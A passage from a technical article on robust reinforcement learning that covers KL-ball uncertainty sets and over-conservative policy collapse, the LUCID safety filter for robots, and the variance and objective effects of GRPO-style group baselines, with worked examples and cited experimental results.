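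If the policy trains against the worst case in a KL ball around each step's prediction, the guaranteed value of starting falls smoothly as the radius grows and reaches zero at about 0.0025 nats. At that point the best policy switches from always starting to never starting, so a small change in the radius can cause a complete collapse. This may be why the walking robots in Li, Krause and Hutter's experiments stood still or barely moved once the penalty weight doubled.

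By Iyengar's formula, a radius of 0.0025 nats corresponds to nearly 800 recorded attempts at every step, so it isn't obviously too large. Whether a radius is too large therefore depends on the length of the task and on the reward the robot can get by not trying.

Some tasks have no safe way to do nothing. A quadrotor that has to move a load along a curve builds up tracking error if it hovers. Where doing nothing is safe, the reward should include a penalty that matches the real harm of leaving the job undone. If that penalty is 1.5 in the example, starting is worthwhile whenever the chance of finishing is above about 4 per cent. An invented penalty would be risky because it would push the robot into attempts it should refuse.

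Inaction can also sustain itself. A robot that stands still collects no data on the actions it avoids, so a refitted simulator is as uncertain about them as before.

### How the worst case at every step adds up

With a radius of 0.01 nats at each step, the worst failure probability q satisfies

q log(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99) = 0.01,

which gives about 0.027. The chance of finishing falls to 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 6 per cent. Starting is now worth −1.2, and the policy gives up.

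If the adversary instead has a single budget of 0.01 nats for the whole rollout, finishing is one event with a nominal probability of 0.37. Using 0.37 instead of 0.01 as the nominal probability in the same equation gives a worst-case probability of about 0.30. Starting is then worth 1.6, so the policy still does the task. The results differ because the per-step limit applies again at every step. In the worst case under that limit, a rollout lasts about 35 steps on average, so the divergence adds up to about 0.35 nats.

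The effect is stronger, in relative terms, when failures are rare:

| Nominal failure probability per step | Chance of finishing | Worst case, 0.01 nats per step | Worst case, 0.01 nats per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 6% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 44% | 86% |

In the second row, the per-step adversary raises the failure probability about eightfold, compared with less than threefold in the first.

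The realistic worst case depends on how the simulator's errors are related. A radius of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 190 records. If all 100 steps share one failure probability, estimated from 190 records, that probability could plausibly be 0.027 at every step, and 6 per cent is a fair lower limit on the chance of finishing. If the steps are 100 different situations, each with its own 190 records and independent errors, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and a 95 per cent lower limit is about 32 per cent. A rectangular uncertainty set, which limits each state and action separately, gives 6 per cent in both cases.

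*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) makes the same criticism of rectangular sets, which in effect assume that all parameters take their worst values at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likens a realistic set to a ball and the rectangular set to the cube around it. In 10 dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube. The worst case often lies in a corner of the cube, where every parameter is at its limit. With 100 parameters, a corner is 10 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

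### Limiting the total error, and what it costs to compute

The direct remedy is a *non-rectangular* uncertainty set, which links the errors in different states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that such links arise naturally when transition probabilities share parameters or when a joint confidence region defines the set. However, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is then NP-hard.

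Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst case is at least as hard as a classic problem, which is to decide whether a tour of a road network can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. In the proof, a traveller earns a reward only in the starting town, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road. The probabilities of arriving in each town must add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do, which links the adversary's choices across towns. To minimise the reward, the adversary must delay every return to the start for as long as possible, ideally by sending the traveller on a tour of all the towns. Computing the worst case therefore shows whether such a tour exists.

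Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, explain that robust value iteration returns an over-conservative policy because it solves the problem for a rectangular uncertainty set around the intended one. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. The algorithm also has to evaluate the worst case, for which they offer a random search that is exact but slow and a faster approximation whose error grows as the set gets further from rectangular.

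Mannor and colleagues instead let the dynamics depart from the nominal model at most D times, with each departure restricted to a given set. If each of 100 steps departs independently with probability 0.05, then by their formula D = 11 is enough to cover all the departures with 95 per cent confidence. In the example above, 11 steps with a failure probability of 0.027 and 89 with 0.01 give a 30 per cent chance of finishing.

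If the adversary must choose in advance the states where departures occur, finding the best policy is NP-hard, although it becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. If the adversary can choose during the rollout and the policy observes each departure afterwards, ordinary dynamic programming works. The algorithm adds the number of remaining departures to the state, which makes the table of values D + 1 times as large. The assumption that departures are visible suits helicopter route planning, because a pilot can see a storm. It suits a learned simulator less well, because a robot can't easily tell from one movement that the friction was slightly higher than predicted. A simulator that always underestimates friction also departs from reality at every step, far more than 11 times.

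A deviation budget can also make it useful to choose actions at random. Suppose two actions lead to different final states, each worth 1, and one of the two rewards may turn out to be 0. Always choosing the same action could then earn 0, while a coin flip between them guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Finding the best deterministic policy is harder, and *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard even with two time periods and a single uncertain reward.

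Factor models are easier to solve. They treat each transition distribution as a known mixture of r uncertain distributions that all states share. The algorithm in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) takes time proportional to r · |S|³ · log²(1/ε). But Grand-Clément shows that the problem is tractable only if rewards don't depend on the next state, and that each policy's worst-case return is then the same as under the corresponding rectangular set. For given future values, the worst version of each shared distribution is the same in every state, so an adversary gains nothing from choosing separately for each state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this to all the known non-rectangular sets that work with a Bellman equation on the original states. Using these sets therefore doesn't make the policy any less cautious than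 using their rectangular versions.

Another option is to limit how fast the physics can change. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the uncertain parameters ψ, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, move by at most L per step:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

If the policy can observe ψ, the values converge as in ordinary robust value iteration, with ψ as part of the state. If it can't, convergence is not guaranteed, but a policy that also sees the previous state and action can partly infer ψ. In tests on simulated robots, the method outperformed standard robust training when the physics changed slowly.

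Of these sets, this one most resembles a simulator with persistent errors, especially when L is small. With a learned simulator, drawing one ensemble member per rollout, as Ni and colleagues do, corresponds to L = 0.

### Implausible latent states and LUCID

An uncertainty set can also cause collapse because it contains situations that can't occur. Nearby latent states may decode to impossible scenes, and a network that predicts failures can output almost any value for them. An adversary searches for the lowest value, so it tends to find states whose value the network underestimates, just as an optimizer searching for the highest value tends to find overestimated ones (the optimizer's curse).

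LUCID, which Seo and Bajcsy presented in October 2026, tries to exclude such states. Let P be the simulator's predicted distribution for the next latent state z′, and let Q be an altered version. LUCID allows Q if

KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ε₁ and Pr[ s(z′) > ε₂ ] ≤ α for z′ drawn from Q.

The first condition is the KL ball, and the second is the *in-distribution constraint*. The score s comes from a density model fitted to the latent states in the training data, and it is high for states unlike any in that data.

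### How LUCID sets the two thresholds

Seo and Bajcsy choose ε₁ and ε₂ by *conformal calibration*, which uses recorded trajectories that they kept out of training. For ε₁ the procedure is:

1. At each transition, compute the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution, which takes the next image into account, and the simulator's prediction, which doesn't.
2. Keep the largest divergence in each trajectory.
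3. Sort the n results and set ε₁ to the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The procedure for ε₂ is the same, but uses the score s. In their first experiment, n is 1,000 and α is 0.01, so k is 991.

A new trajectory stays within the threshold at every transition with probability at least 1 − α, provided it comes from the same source as the old ones. Its largest divergence is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Because the proof uses only ranks, it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the simulator, though a poor simulator gets a larger radius.

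The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new trajectories is equally likely. Independent recordings made by the same robot and policy under the same conditions meet this assumption. Trajectories from a new policy that visits different states may violate it, and Seo and Bajcsy warn that the guarantee can weaken as the adversary steers imagined rollouts away from the recorded data.

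The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and trajectories, so coverage can be much worse in particular situations. Having few trajectories limits how strong the guarantee can be. The real-robot experiment used 50, and no threshold based on 50 trajectories can guarantee coverage above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Calibrating ε₂ limits how often LUCID rejects realistic states, but it doesn't limit how many impossible ones LUCID accepts. That depends on the quality of the density model.

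Calibration doesn't stop errors from accumulating either. The radius reflects the largest error in a whole trajectory, but the adversary can apply an error that large at every step. LUCID's set is rectangular, so its worst case can still combine errors that would never occur together.

### How LUCID trains against the worst case

Searching over all allowed distributions is infeasible in a latent space with up to about 1,000 dimensions, so Seo and Bajcsy train a *disturbance network* that shifts the simulator's prediction. For a Gaussian prediction, it changes the mean and standard deviation of each latent number, and for a categorical one, it changes the class probabilities. The shift is zero at the start of training.

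A second network, the safety policy, learns to avoid failure despite these shifts. The value of a latent state is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a min_Q E_{z′∼Q}[V(z′)] },

where ℓ(z) is a learned safety margin that is negative in a failure. V is therefore roughly the smallest margin that the safety policy can maintain from z onwards in the worst case. The disturbance network lowers V and pays a penalty when it exceeds either threshold, so the thresholds aren't hard limits. Seo and Bajcsy update it two to four times as often as the safety policy, so that it can keep up.

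While the robot is running, the filter uses the task policy's action if that action's worst-case value is positive, and the safety policy's action otherwise. V doesn't reward finishing the task, so a filter that blocks every useful action can still satisfy its objective perfectly. The main protection against collapse is therefore a plausible uncertainty set.

### What happens when the set is too large or too small

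Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a circular obstacle. The learned simulator's only observations are images. In one version the steering randomly reverses, and in the other random pushes move the car. The true dynamics are known, so they could compute which states are unsafe in the worst case. The table gives the percentage of safe states that each filter misclassified as unsafe, and the percentage of unsafe states that it misclassified as safe.

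| Uncertainty set | Reversed steering: safe called unsafe | Reversed steering: unsafe called safe | Pushes: safe called unsafe | Pushes: unsafe called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Half the KL radius | 1.1 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| Double the KL radius | 12.6 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.7 |
| No in-distribution constraint | 38.1 | 0.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |

With random pushes, doubling the KL radius made the filter reject almost three quarters of the safe states, while halving it made the filter miss more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. The useful range was narrower than a factor of four, as with the penalty weight for walking robots. Removing the in-distribution constraint without changing the radius harmed the filter at least as much as doubling the radius.

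A further test supports the explanation that the adversary exploits errors at unfamiliar states. Seo and Bajcsy changed the disturbance network's objective from producing the worst outcome to producing the best. Without the in-distribution constraint, the simulated outcomes included escapes from states where a crash was unavoidable, and the filter classified 32 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 6 per cent for the full method. Errors at unfamiliar latent states can therefore produce false successes as well as false failures.

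### Block pouring and a real robot

In the block-pouring task, the filters had to protect policies that react to camera images. The next table shows results for a policy trained with DreamerV3, first with random mass, friction and bounciness and then with fixed physics. The CVaR filter averages the worst 10% of outcomes under the unaltered simulator.

| Filter | Random physics: success | Random physics: failure | Fixed physics: success | Fixed physics: failure |
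|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 43% | 56% |
| Trained in the nominal model | 45% | 54% | 60% | 39% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 39% | 48% | 0% | 34% |
| LUCID without in-distribution constraint | 0% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 81% | 18% |

With fixed physics, the filter without the constraint clearly collapsed, with no successes and a failure rate that rounds to zero. With random physics it also had no successes, but the robot failed 43 per cent of the time, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation there. A safety policy that has learned to avoid impossible events may also choose poor actions when it faces real events.

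The CVaR filter also had no successes with fixed physics, although it has no adversary. Random samples from a large latent space can also include implausible states, and CVaR puts most of the weight on the worst samples.

LUCID raised success and reduced failures with both random and fixed physics. The gain was smaller for a second policy, trained by imitation. With random physics, its success rate rose from 55 to 63 per cent and its failure rate fell from 42 to 24 per cent. The fixed-physics results show that LUCID can also help when the only uncertainty comes from the simulator's errors and from what the cameras can't see.

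A real Franka arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. With LUCID as a safety filter, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

They also used the disturbance network to choose between actions. A vision–language–action model generated eight sequences of 16 actions, the simulator predicted a plausible bad outcome for each, and the arm carried out the sequence with the best predicted outcome. The success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent, but with only 20 trials per method, two equally good methods would differ by that much about 6 per cent of the time. Without the in-distribution constraint, the simulator predicted failures even for safe sequences, which left little basis for choosing between them.

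## Group-relative baselines: what they do to variance and to the objective

Sim2Act evaluates an action by comparing its reward with the other rewards in its perturbation group. Many recent methods for training large policies also compare rewards within a group. The comparison reduces the variance of the policy gradient, but it doesn't make a policy robust or prevent a robust policy from becoming over-conservative.

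### Why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged

The policy gradient multiplies an action's reward by ∇ log π(a | s), which is called the *score*. Suppose we first subtract a number b from the reward, where b may depend on the state but not on the action. This changes the expected gradient by b times the expected score, which is zero:

E[∇ log π(a | s)] = Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

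The number b is the *baseline*. Subtracting it is an example of the *control variate* method, a standard way to reduce noise when estimating an average from samples. To estimate the average of X, we subtract a multiple of a quantity Y whose average we know is zero. The estimate stays correct on average, and if X and Y tend to rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels. Here X is the reward times the score, Y is the score, and b is the multiple.

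Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, and left earns 103 while right earns 101. If the policy's one parameter is the log-odds of going left, the score is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Without a baseline, the update is +51.5 after left and −50.5 after right. The true gradient is their average, 0.5, so a single sample is a very noisy estimate of it. With a baseline of 102, the update is +0.5 after either action.

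The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared norm of the score (the gradient of the log-probability). Most algorithms instead use the unweighted average reward from the state, which is usually close to the optimal baseline. PPO trains a critic to predict this unweighted average.

### Using the group's mean reward

Without a critic, we can sample M actions from the same state and use their mean reward, R̄, as the baseline. This mean includes the action's own reward, so it does depend on the action. The other rewards drop out of the expected gradient, but the action's own share, Rᵢ/M, does not:

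E[∇ log π(aᵢ | s) · (Rᵢ − R̄)] = (1 − 1/M) · ∇J.

A *leave-one-out* mean, which averages only the other M − 1 rewards, removes the factor of 1 − 1/M. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that advantages computed with the two means differ by exactly this factor in every group, not only on average. With eight actions, the ordinary group mean shortens the update by 12.5 per cent. A higher learning rate makes up for this if all groups are the same size, but if sizes vary, small groups count for less.

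*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) made this kind of baseline popular. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO for training language models on mathematics. A critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory. For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. Sample G answers from the current policy and compute their rewards.
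2. Give each answer the advantage Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. Update the policy to increase the average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ), where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when it was sampled.

The original version also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. The *clip* in step 3, which comes from PPO, removes the incentive to keep changing an answer's probability once the change in the favoured direction exceeds ε. This matters when an algorithm reuses samples. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a small language model with 32 successive updates on each batch of answers. Runs with a clip did about as well as training on fresh answers, while runs without one lost 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

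### GRPO inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator can start any number of rollouts from the same situation, which is hard to do with a real robot. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) uses this ability. Its simulator is a video model with 600 million parameters, trained on recordings from many robots. The policy is a vision–language–action model already trained to imitate demonstrations. During training, the policy runs eight times from the same image and instruction, for up to 40 steps each time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, gives each imagined rollout a reward of 1 if the task appears complete and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the eight rewards.

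Sharma and colleagues tested the resulting policy on a real WidowX arm, with 50 trials per task. The table also shows three alternatives: the starting policy, the same policy after further training to imitate the imagined rollouts that a vision–language model had accepted, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of this robot.

| Task | Starting policy | Imitation of imagined successes | SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
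|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29.3% | 45.0% | 67.5% |

World-Gymnast did much better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, although its training set didn't include these tasks and SIMPLER's did. Imitating imagined successes hardly helped, even though it used the same simulator as World-Gymnast. Unlike imitation, GRPO also learns from failures and keeps collecting rollouts from the improved policy. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences or compare the group mean with a critic.

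The comparison with SIMPLER also involves different rewards. The starting policy rarely finished a task in SIMPLER, so in most groups all eight rewards were zero and there was no gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for progress in SIMPLER but not in the learned simulator.

*Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with a simulator that predicts touch as well as images. GRPO raised one policy's average success over four tasks on a real two-armed robot from 59.1 to 70.8 per cent, and a weaker policy's from 11.2 to 19.1 per cent. The weaker policy never succeeded on two of the tasks, before or after training. It probably never succeeded on those tasks in the simulator either, in which case every attempt in a group failed and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

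A group baseline does not protect against false successes, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an isolated false success an especially large advantage. In World-Gymnast, if the judge wrongly accepts one of eight failed rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5. When four of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets 0.94.

This does harm mainly when the errors are consistent, because random errors largely average out while consistent errors change what the policy learns. Hou flipped 10 per cent of the judge's verdicts at random and still obtained 91 and 106 per cent of the normal improvement in two runs. When the judge checked only the format of the answer, the figures were 30 and 16 per cent. A learned simulator's errors are more like those of the format check, because they tend to favour the same actions each time.

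### One state or several perturbed states

All rollouts in a World-Gymnast group start from the same state, so their rewards differ only because of the actions and chance. A perturbation group in Sim2Act contains one action from each of several states, some harder than others.

Suppose the rewards from four perturbed states are 10, 12, 2 and 4. Their mean is 7, so the advantages are 3, 5, −5 and −3. The update makes the action taken in the third state less likely there, even if 2 was the best reward available in that state.

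This mistake averages out. Suppose the only other action in the third state earns 0, and the policy picks each action half the time. The leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean of the other three rewards, is 8.67.

| Action in the third state | Reward | Advantage | Change in log-odds of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | −6.67 | −3.33 |
| Worse | 0 | −8.67 | +4.33 |
| Average | | | +0.50 |

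Both actions get a negative advantage, but the worse action's is more negative, so the better action gains on average. The average of 0.5 equals the true gradient. In general, the simulator draws the perturbed states before the policy acts, so the other rewards don't depend on the action, and subtracting their mean adds no bias. Including the action's own reward in the mean only scales the expected gradient by 1 − 1/M, as before.

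However, the variance is much larger. The update's standard deviation is 3.83, so it takes an average over about 60 groups to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 1, the average reward in the third state, the update would be +0.5 every time.

The remedy is to try several actions in each perturbed state and compare them only with each other. Suppose two actions in each of the four states earn rewards of 10 and 8 in the first state, 12 and 10 in the second, 2 and 0 in the third, and 4 and 2 in the fourth. The variance of the eight rewards around their overall mean is 18. Differences between the states' means account for 17 of this, and differences between actions in the same state account for 1. Using each state's mean reward as its baseline therefore reduces the variance of the advantages from 18 to 1.

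Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this decomposition in *Stratified GRPO*, for language models that search the web before answering. They compare answers only with others that used the same number of searches, and report gains of up to 11.3 points over GRPO. They call the offset between an overall baseline and separate ones a bias. In their setting, however, separate baselines discard useful information, because the model chooses how often to search. Comparing only answers with two searches teaches it how to use two searches, but not whether two are better than one. They blend both baselines for stability, which also keeps part of the comparison between search counts. Separate baselines for perturbed states don't have this problem, since the policy doesn't choose the perturbation.

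The same idea works for disturbances that continue throughout a rollout. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that assigns arriving jobs to one of two servers. If a burst of large jobs arrives next, the queues grow whichever server the program picked, so a good choice looks bad. The paper proves that the baseline may depend on the whole sequence of disturbances, including future ones that the policy can't see, as long as the policy's actions don't influence the disturbances. In this example, such a baseline made the gradient's variance 50 times smaller and raised the test reward by 33 per cent.

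Engineers can estimate this baseline by running the policy several times against the same disturbances. In a learned simulator, they can do this by storing the random numbers from one rollout and reusing them in the others.

### The objective stays the average

A group of perturbed states with a plain group baseline has the expected update

(1 − 1/M) · ∇ E_s̃[ E_a[ R(s̃, a) ] ],

where s̃ is a perturbed state. Apart from the factor, this is the gradient of the average reward over perturbations, the same objective as in domain randomisation. A policy trained this way can become more robust than one trained only on unperturbed states, but the perturbed states produce that gain, and any unbiased baseline would lead to the same objective.

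In the earlier example, action A always earns 0.5, while action B earns 1 in nine of ten perturbed states and 0 in the tenth. With a baseline of 0.7, A's average advantage is −0.2 and B's is +0.2. The policy learns to choose B, as it would without a baseline. To make it choose A, the objective has to give the tenth state more weight, for instance with CVaR or exponential tilting.

For the same reason, a baseline can't prevent over-conservative collapse. In the earlier task with 100 steps, an adversary with a separate budget at each step made starting the task worth −1.2, while not starting was worth 0. Subtracting a baseline of −0.6 changes these values to −0.6 and +0.6, so not starting is still better by 1.2 and the policy still learns not to start. An uncertainty penalty that lowers all rewards in a group by the same amount has no effect on the update.

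Lower variance helps training reach the best policy for its objective with fewer samples. Mao and colleagues found that their baseline improved RARL when the adversary's disturbances were very noisy, so engineers can combine the baseline with adversarial training.

### What division by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's second operation, dividing by σ, does change the objective. Bay and Yearick show how for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of G attempts succeed, then σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each success has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failure has −k/(Gσ). Let s₊ be the average score of the successes and s₋ that of the failures. Averaging advantage times score over the group gives

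k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋).

Without dividing by σ, the factor is σ² instead of σ. A group with one success in eight attempts then moves the policy 44 per cent as far as a group with four successes, for the same difference in scores, compared with 66 per cent when the division is included. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

The identity is exact for every group size, and for large groups it gives a known result. If p is the probability of success from a given state, the algorithm without division maximises the average of p, and with division it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of the second function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 4.6 at both 5 and 95 per cent. Division therefore gives extra weight both to states where the policy nearly always fails and to states where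 it nearly always succeeds.

The effect on robustness depends on how good the policy already is. The next table compares policies by their success rates in two equally likely perturbed states, each with its own group.

| Success rates | Average | Worst | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 2.21 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.60 | 2.36 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
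| 0.02 and 0.60 | 0.310 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

When success rates are low, GRPO's objective ranks a policy with even success rates above an uneven one with a slightly higher average. When success rates are high, it ranks the uneven policy first even if that policy has a lower average and a lower worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore make a policy less robust once it already succeeds most of the time.

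When each group covers several perturbed states, dividing by the standard deviation can also give two groups almost the same influence on the policy, even if the perturbations matter far more in one of them. For example, if the rewards in one group are 10, 12, 2 and 4, their standard deviation is 4.12 and the advantages are 0.73, 1.21, −1.21 and −0.73. If the perturbations in another group hardly matter and the rewards are 7.1, 7.2, 6.8 and 6.9, their standard deviation is 0.16 and the advantages are 0.63, 1.26, −1.26 and −0.63.

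The division may have only a modest effect in practice. Bay and Yearick calculated its effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using a language model's measured success rates. In the limit of large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent received 13.9 per cent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simplified training run with groups of eight, the figures were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent. Hou compared four variants of GRPO that normalise in different ways, and their average accuracies differed by at most 4 points. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points.

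Groups with identical rewards are common. In Bay and Yearick's data, 44 per cent of problems would give identical rewards across eight attempts, and 17 per cent would across 64. Many systems, including World-Gymnast, discard these groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. If a policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time in some state, a success there has a true advantage of 0.01. But any group of eight that is kept contains at least one failure, so its successes have an advantage of at least 0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation.

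A biased advantage doesn't necessarily bias the gradient. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so replacing them with groups from other randomly drawn states multiplies the expected gradient by a single factor. Resampling the same state until its group is mixed, however, changes the relative weight of states. With groups of eight, a state with a 99 per cent success rate would count about 13 times as much as before, while one with a 50 per cent success rate would count less than 1 per cent more.

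### How many actions to try in each state

With a fixed number of simulator rollouts, engineers can try many actions in a few states or a few actions in many states. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate the best division in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, published in November 2026. They study language models, so their states are questions and their actions are answers. With B states and G actions in each, a leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the mean squared error of the gradient is

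c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from state to state, and c₂ and c₃ measure the noise from sampling actions within a state. If the total N = BG is fixed, the error is proportional to

c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1).

Larger groups raise the first term because they leave room for fewer states, and lower the last because the baseline becomes more accurate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size,

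G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio c₃/c₁ partway through training on five tasks. For three of them, the ratio was 7 (converting numbers between bases), 291 (school mathematics) and 507 (a collection of harder problems). The best group sizes for these tasks are therefore about 4, 18 and 24, respectively.

The exact group size matters little near the optimum. With the estimates for school mathematics, groups of 8 raise the error by 4 per cent and groups of 64 by 10 per cent, compared with groups of 18. Groups of 2 raise it by 73 per cent.

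Their algorithm re-estimates the group size during training, which takes 7 to 10 per cent more time. A model trained this way averaged 45.1 per cent on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5 per cent for the best fixed size, 64, and 40.8 per cent for the worst, 4. However, a size of 32 averaged only 41.4 per cent, well below both 16 and 64, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

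The formula also gives a rough guide to how many perturbed states to sample and how many actions to try in each. If the same action is best in all the perturbed states around a situation, their gradients are similar and c₁ is small, so it is better to try many actions in a few states. If the best action differs between states, c₁ is larger, and it is better to sample more states with fewer actions in each. Each state still needs at least two actions to have its own baseline.

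### Mixing clean and noisy rollouts in one group

Comparing perturbed and unperturbed rollouts within a group might seem to reward robustness directly, as Jerge, Pelczar and Downes argue in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (August 2026). They train a vision–language model on geometry problems. For each problem, the model generates six answers normally and six with Gaussian noise added to its internal representation of the problem. The noise affects only the choice of the first token and fades out over training. GRPO then compares all 12 answers.

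Let R̄_c be the mean reward of the clean answers and R̄_n that of the noisy ones. The advantage of a clean answer is

(Rᵢ − R̄_c)/σ + (R̄_c − R̄_n)/(2σ).

For a noisy answer, R̄_n replaces R̄_c in the first term, and the second term, which Jerge and colleagues call the *contrast*, has the opposite sign. When noise lowers the success rate, the contrast favours all the clean answers over all the noisy ones. Jerge and colleagues argue that this pushes the model towards answers that noise doesn't affect.

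We can test this by computing the expected update, at first without the division by σ. We assume that the algorithm computes each answer's score from the probabilities that generated it, including the noise for noisy answers. The contrast then behaves like any other baseline. The other answers' rewards drop out, and only the answer's own reward remains, with a weight of 1/12. The first term contributes 1 − 1/6 of the ordinary gradient and the contrast adds 1/12, for a total of 11/12, the usual factor for a group of 12.

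The update therefore follows the average of the clean and noisy success rates, and does not separately push them to be equal. Under this objective, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time without noise and 50 per cent with it scores the same as one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time in both cases. If the noisy half had 80 per cent of the weight, the uneven model would score 0.58 and the even one would still score 0.7.

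In a large group, dividing by σ multiplies the gradients of the noisy half and the clean half by the same number, which depends only on their average success rate. This changes how much one problem counts relative to another, but the two halves keep the same weight relative to each other, so the division doesn't restore the contrast.

Unlike this calculation, the actual method computes the scores of the noisy answers from the clean probabilities, without correcting for the noise used to sample them. The average score of the noisy answers is then no longer zero, and part of the contrast remains.

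For example, suppose the model can begin an answer with X, which always leads to a correct answer, or Y, which never does. The clean model chooses X 80 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent with noise. The clean score is +0.2 for X and −0.8 for Y, which averages 0 over the clean answers but −0.3 over the noisy ones. The success rates differ by 0.3, so the contrast adds −0.15 to each noisy answer's advantage before division. Multiplying this by the noisy answers' average score of −0.3 gives a push of +0.045 towards X. Averaged over a large group, the contrast supplies about 10 per cent of the update.

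The surviving part pushes the model towards the beginning that earns more, as ordinary training does. A model that is more certain of X may also be harder for noise to divert, but training without noise would make it more certain too. Clipping doesn't correct the mismatch, because it uses the ratio of the new clean probability to the old one, which starts at 1 even for noisy answers.

The experiments show a small gain. On five benchmarks other than the training task, average accuracy rose from 52.0 per cent with plain GRPO to 53.0 with weak noise and 53.5 with the strongest noise, but an intermediate level gave 50.7. In a second pair of runs, the method with weak noise beat plain GRPO by 0.7 points. A smaller model didn't improve. None of the tests added noise, so they measure how well the model handles new problems, not how well it tolerates perturbations. Jerge and colleagues mention groups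 of 12 only for methods that generate answers in two passes, so plain GRPO may have had only six answers per problem.

They also tried using each noise vector twice, once with its sign reversed. Each answer's noise still had the same distribution, but average accuracy fell to 50.1 per cent, below plain GRPO. They conclude that the method works because the noise is independent. If the algorithm scored each answer with the probabilities that generated it and didn't divide by σ, pairing wouldn't change the expected update. The drop could therefore come from the mismatched probabilities or from the division. But one benchmark, on which accuracy fell by 8.6 points, accounts for about nine tenths of the drop below plain GRPO, so we can conclude little about the other four.

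## Sim2Act: groups of perturbed states in a supply-chain simulator

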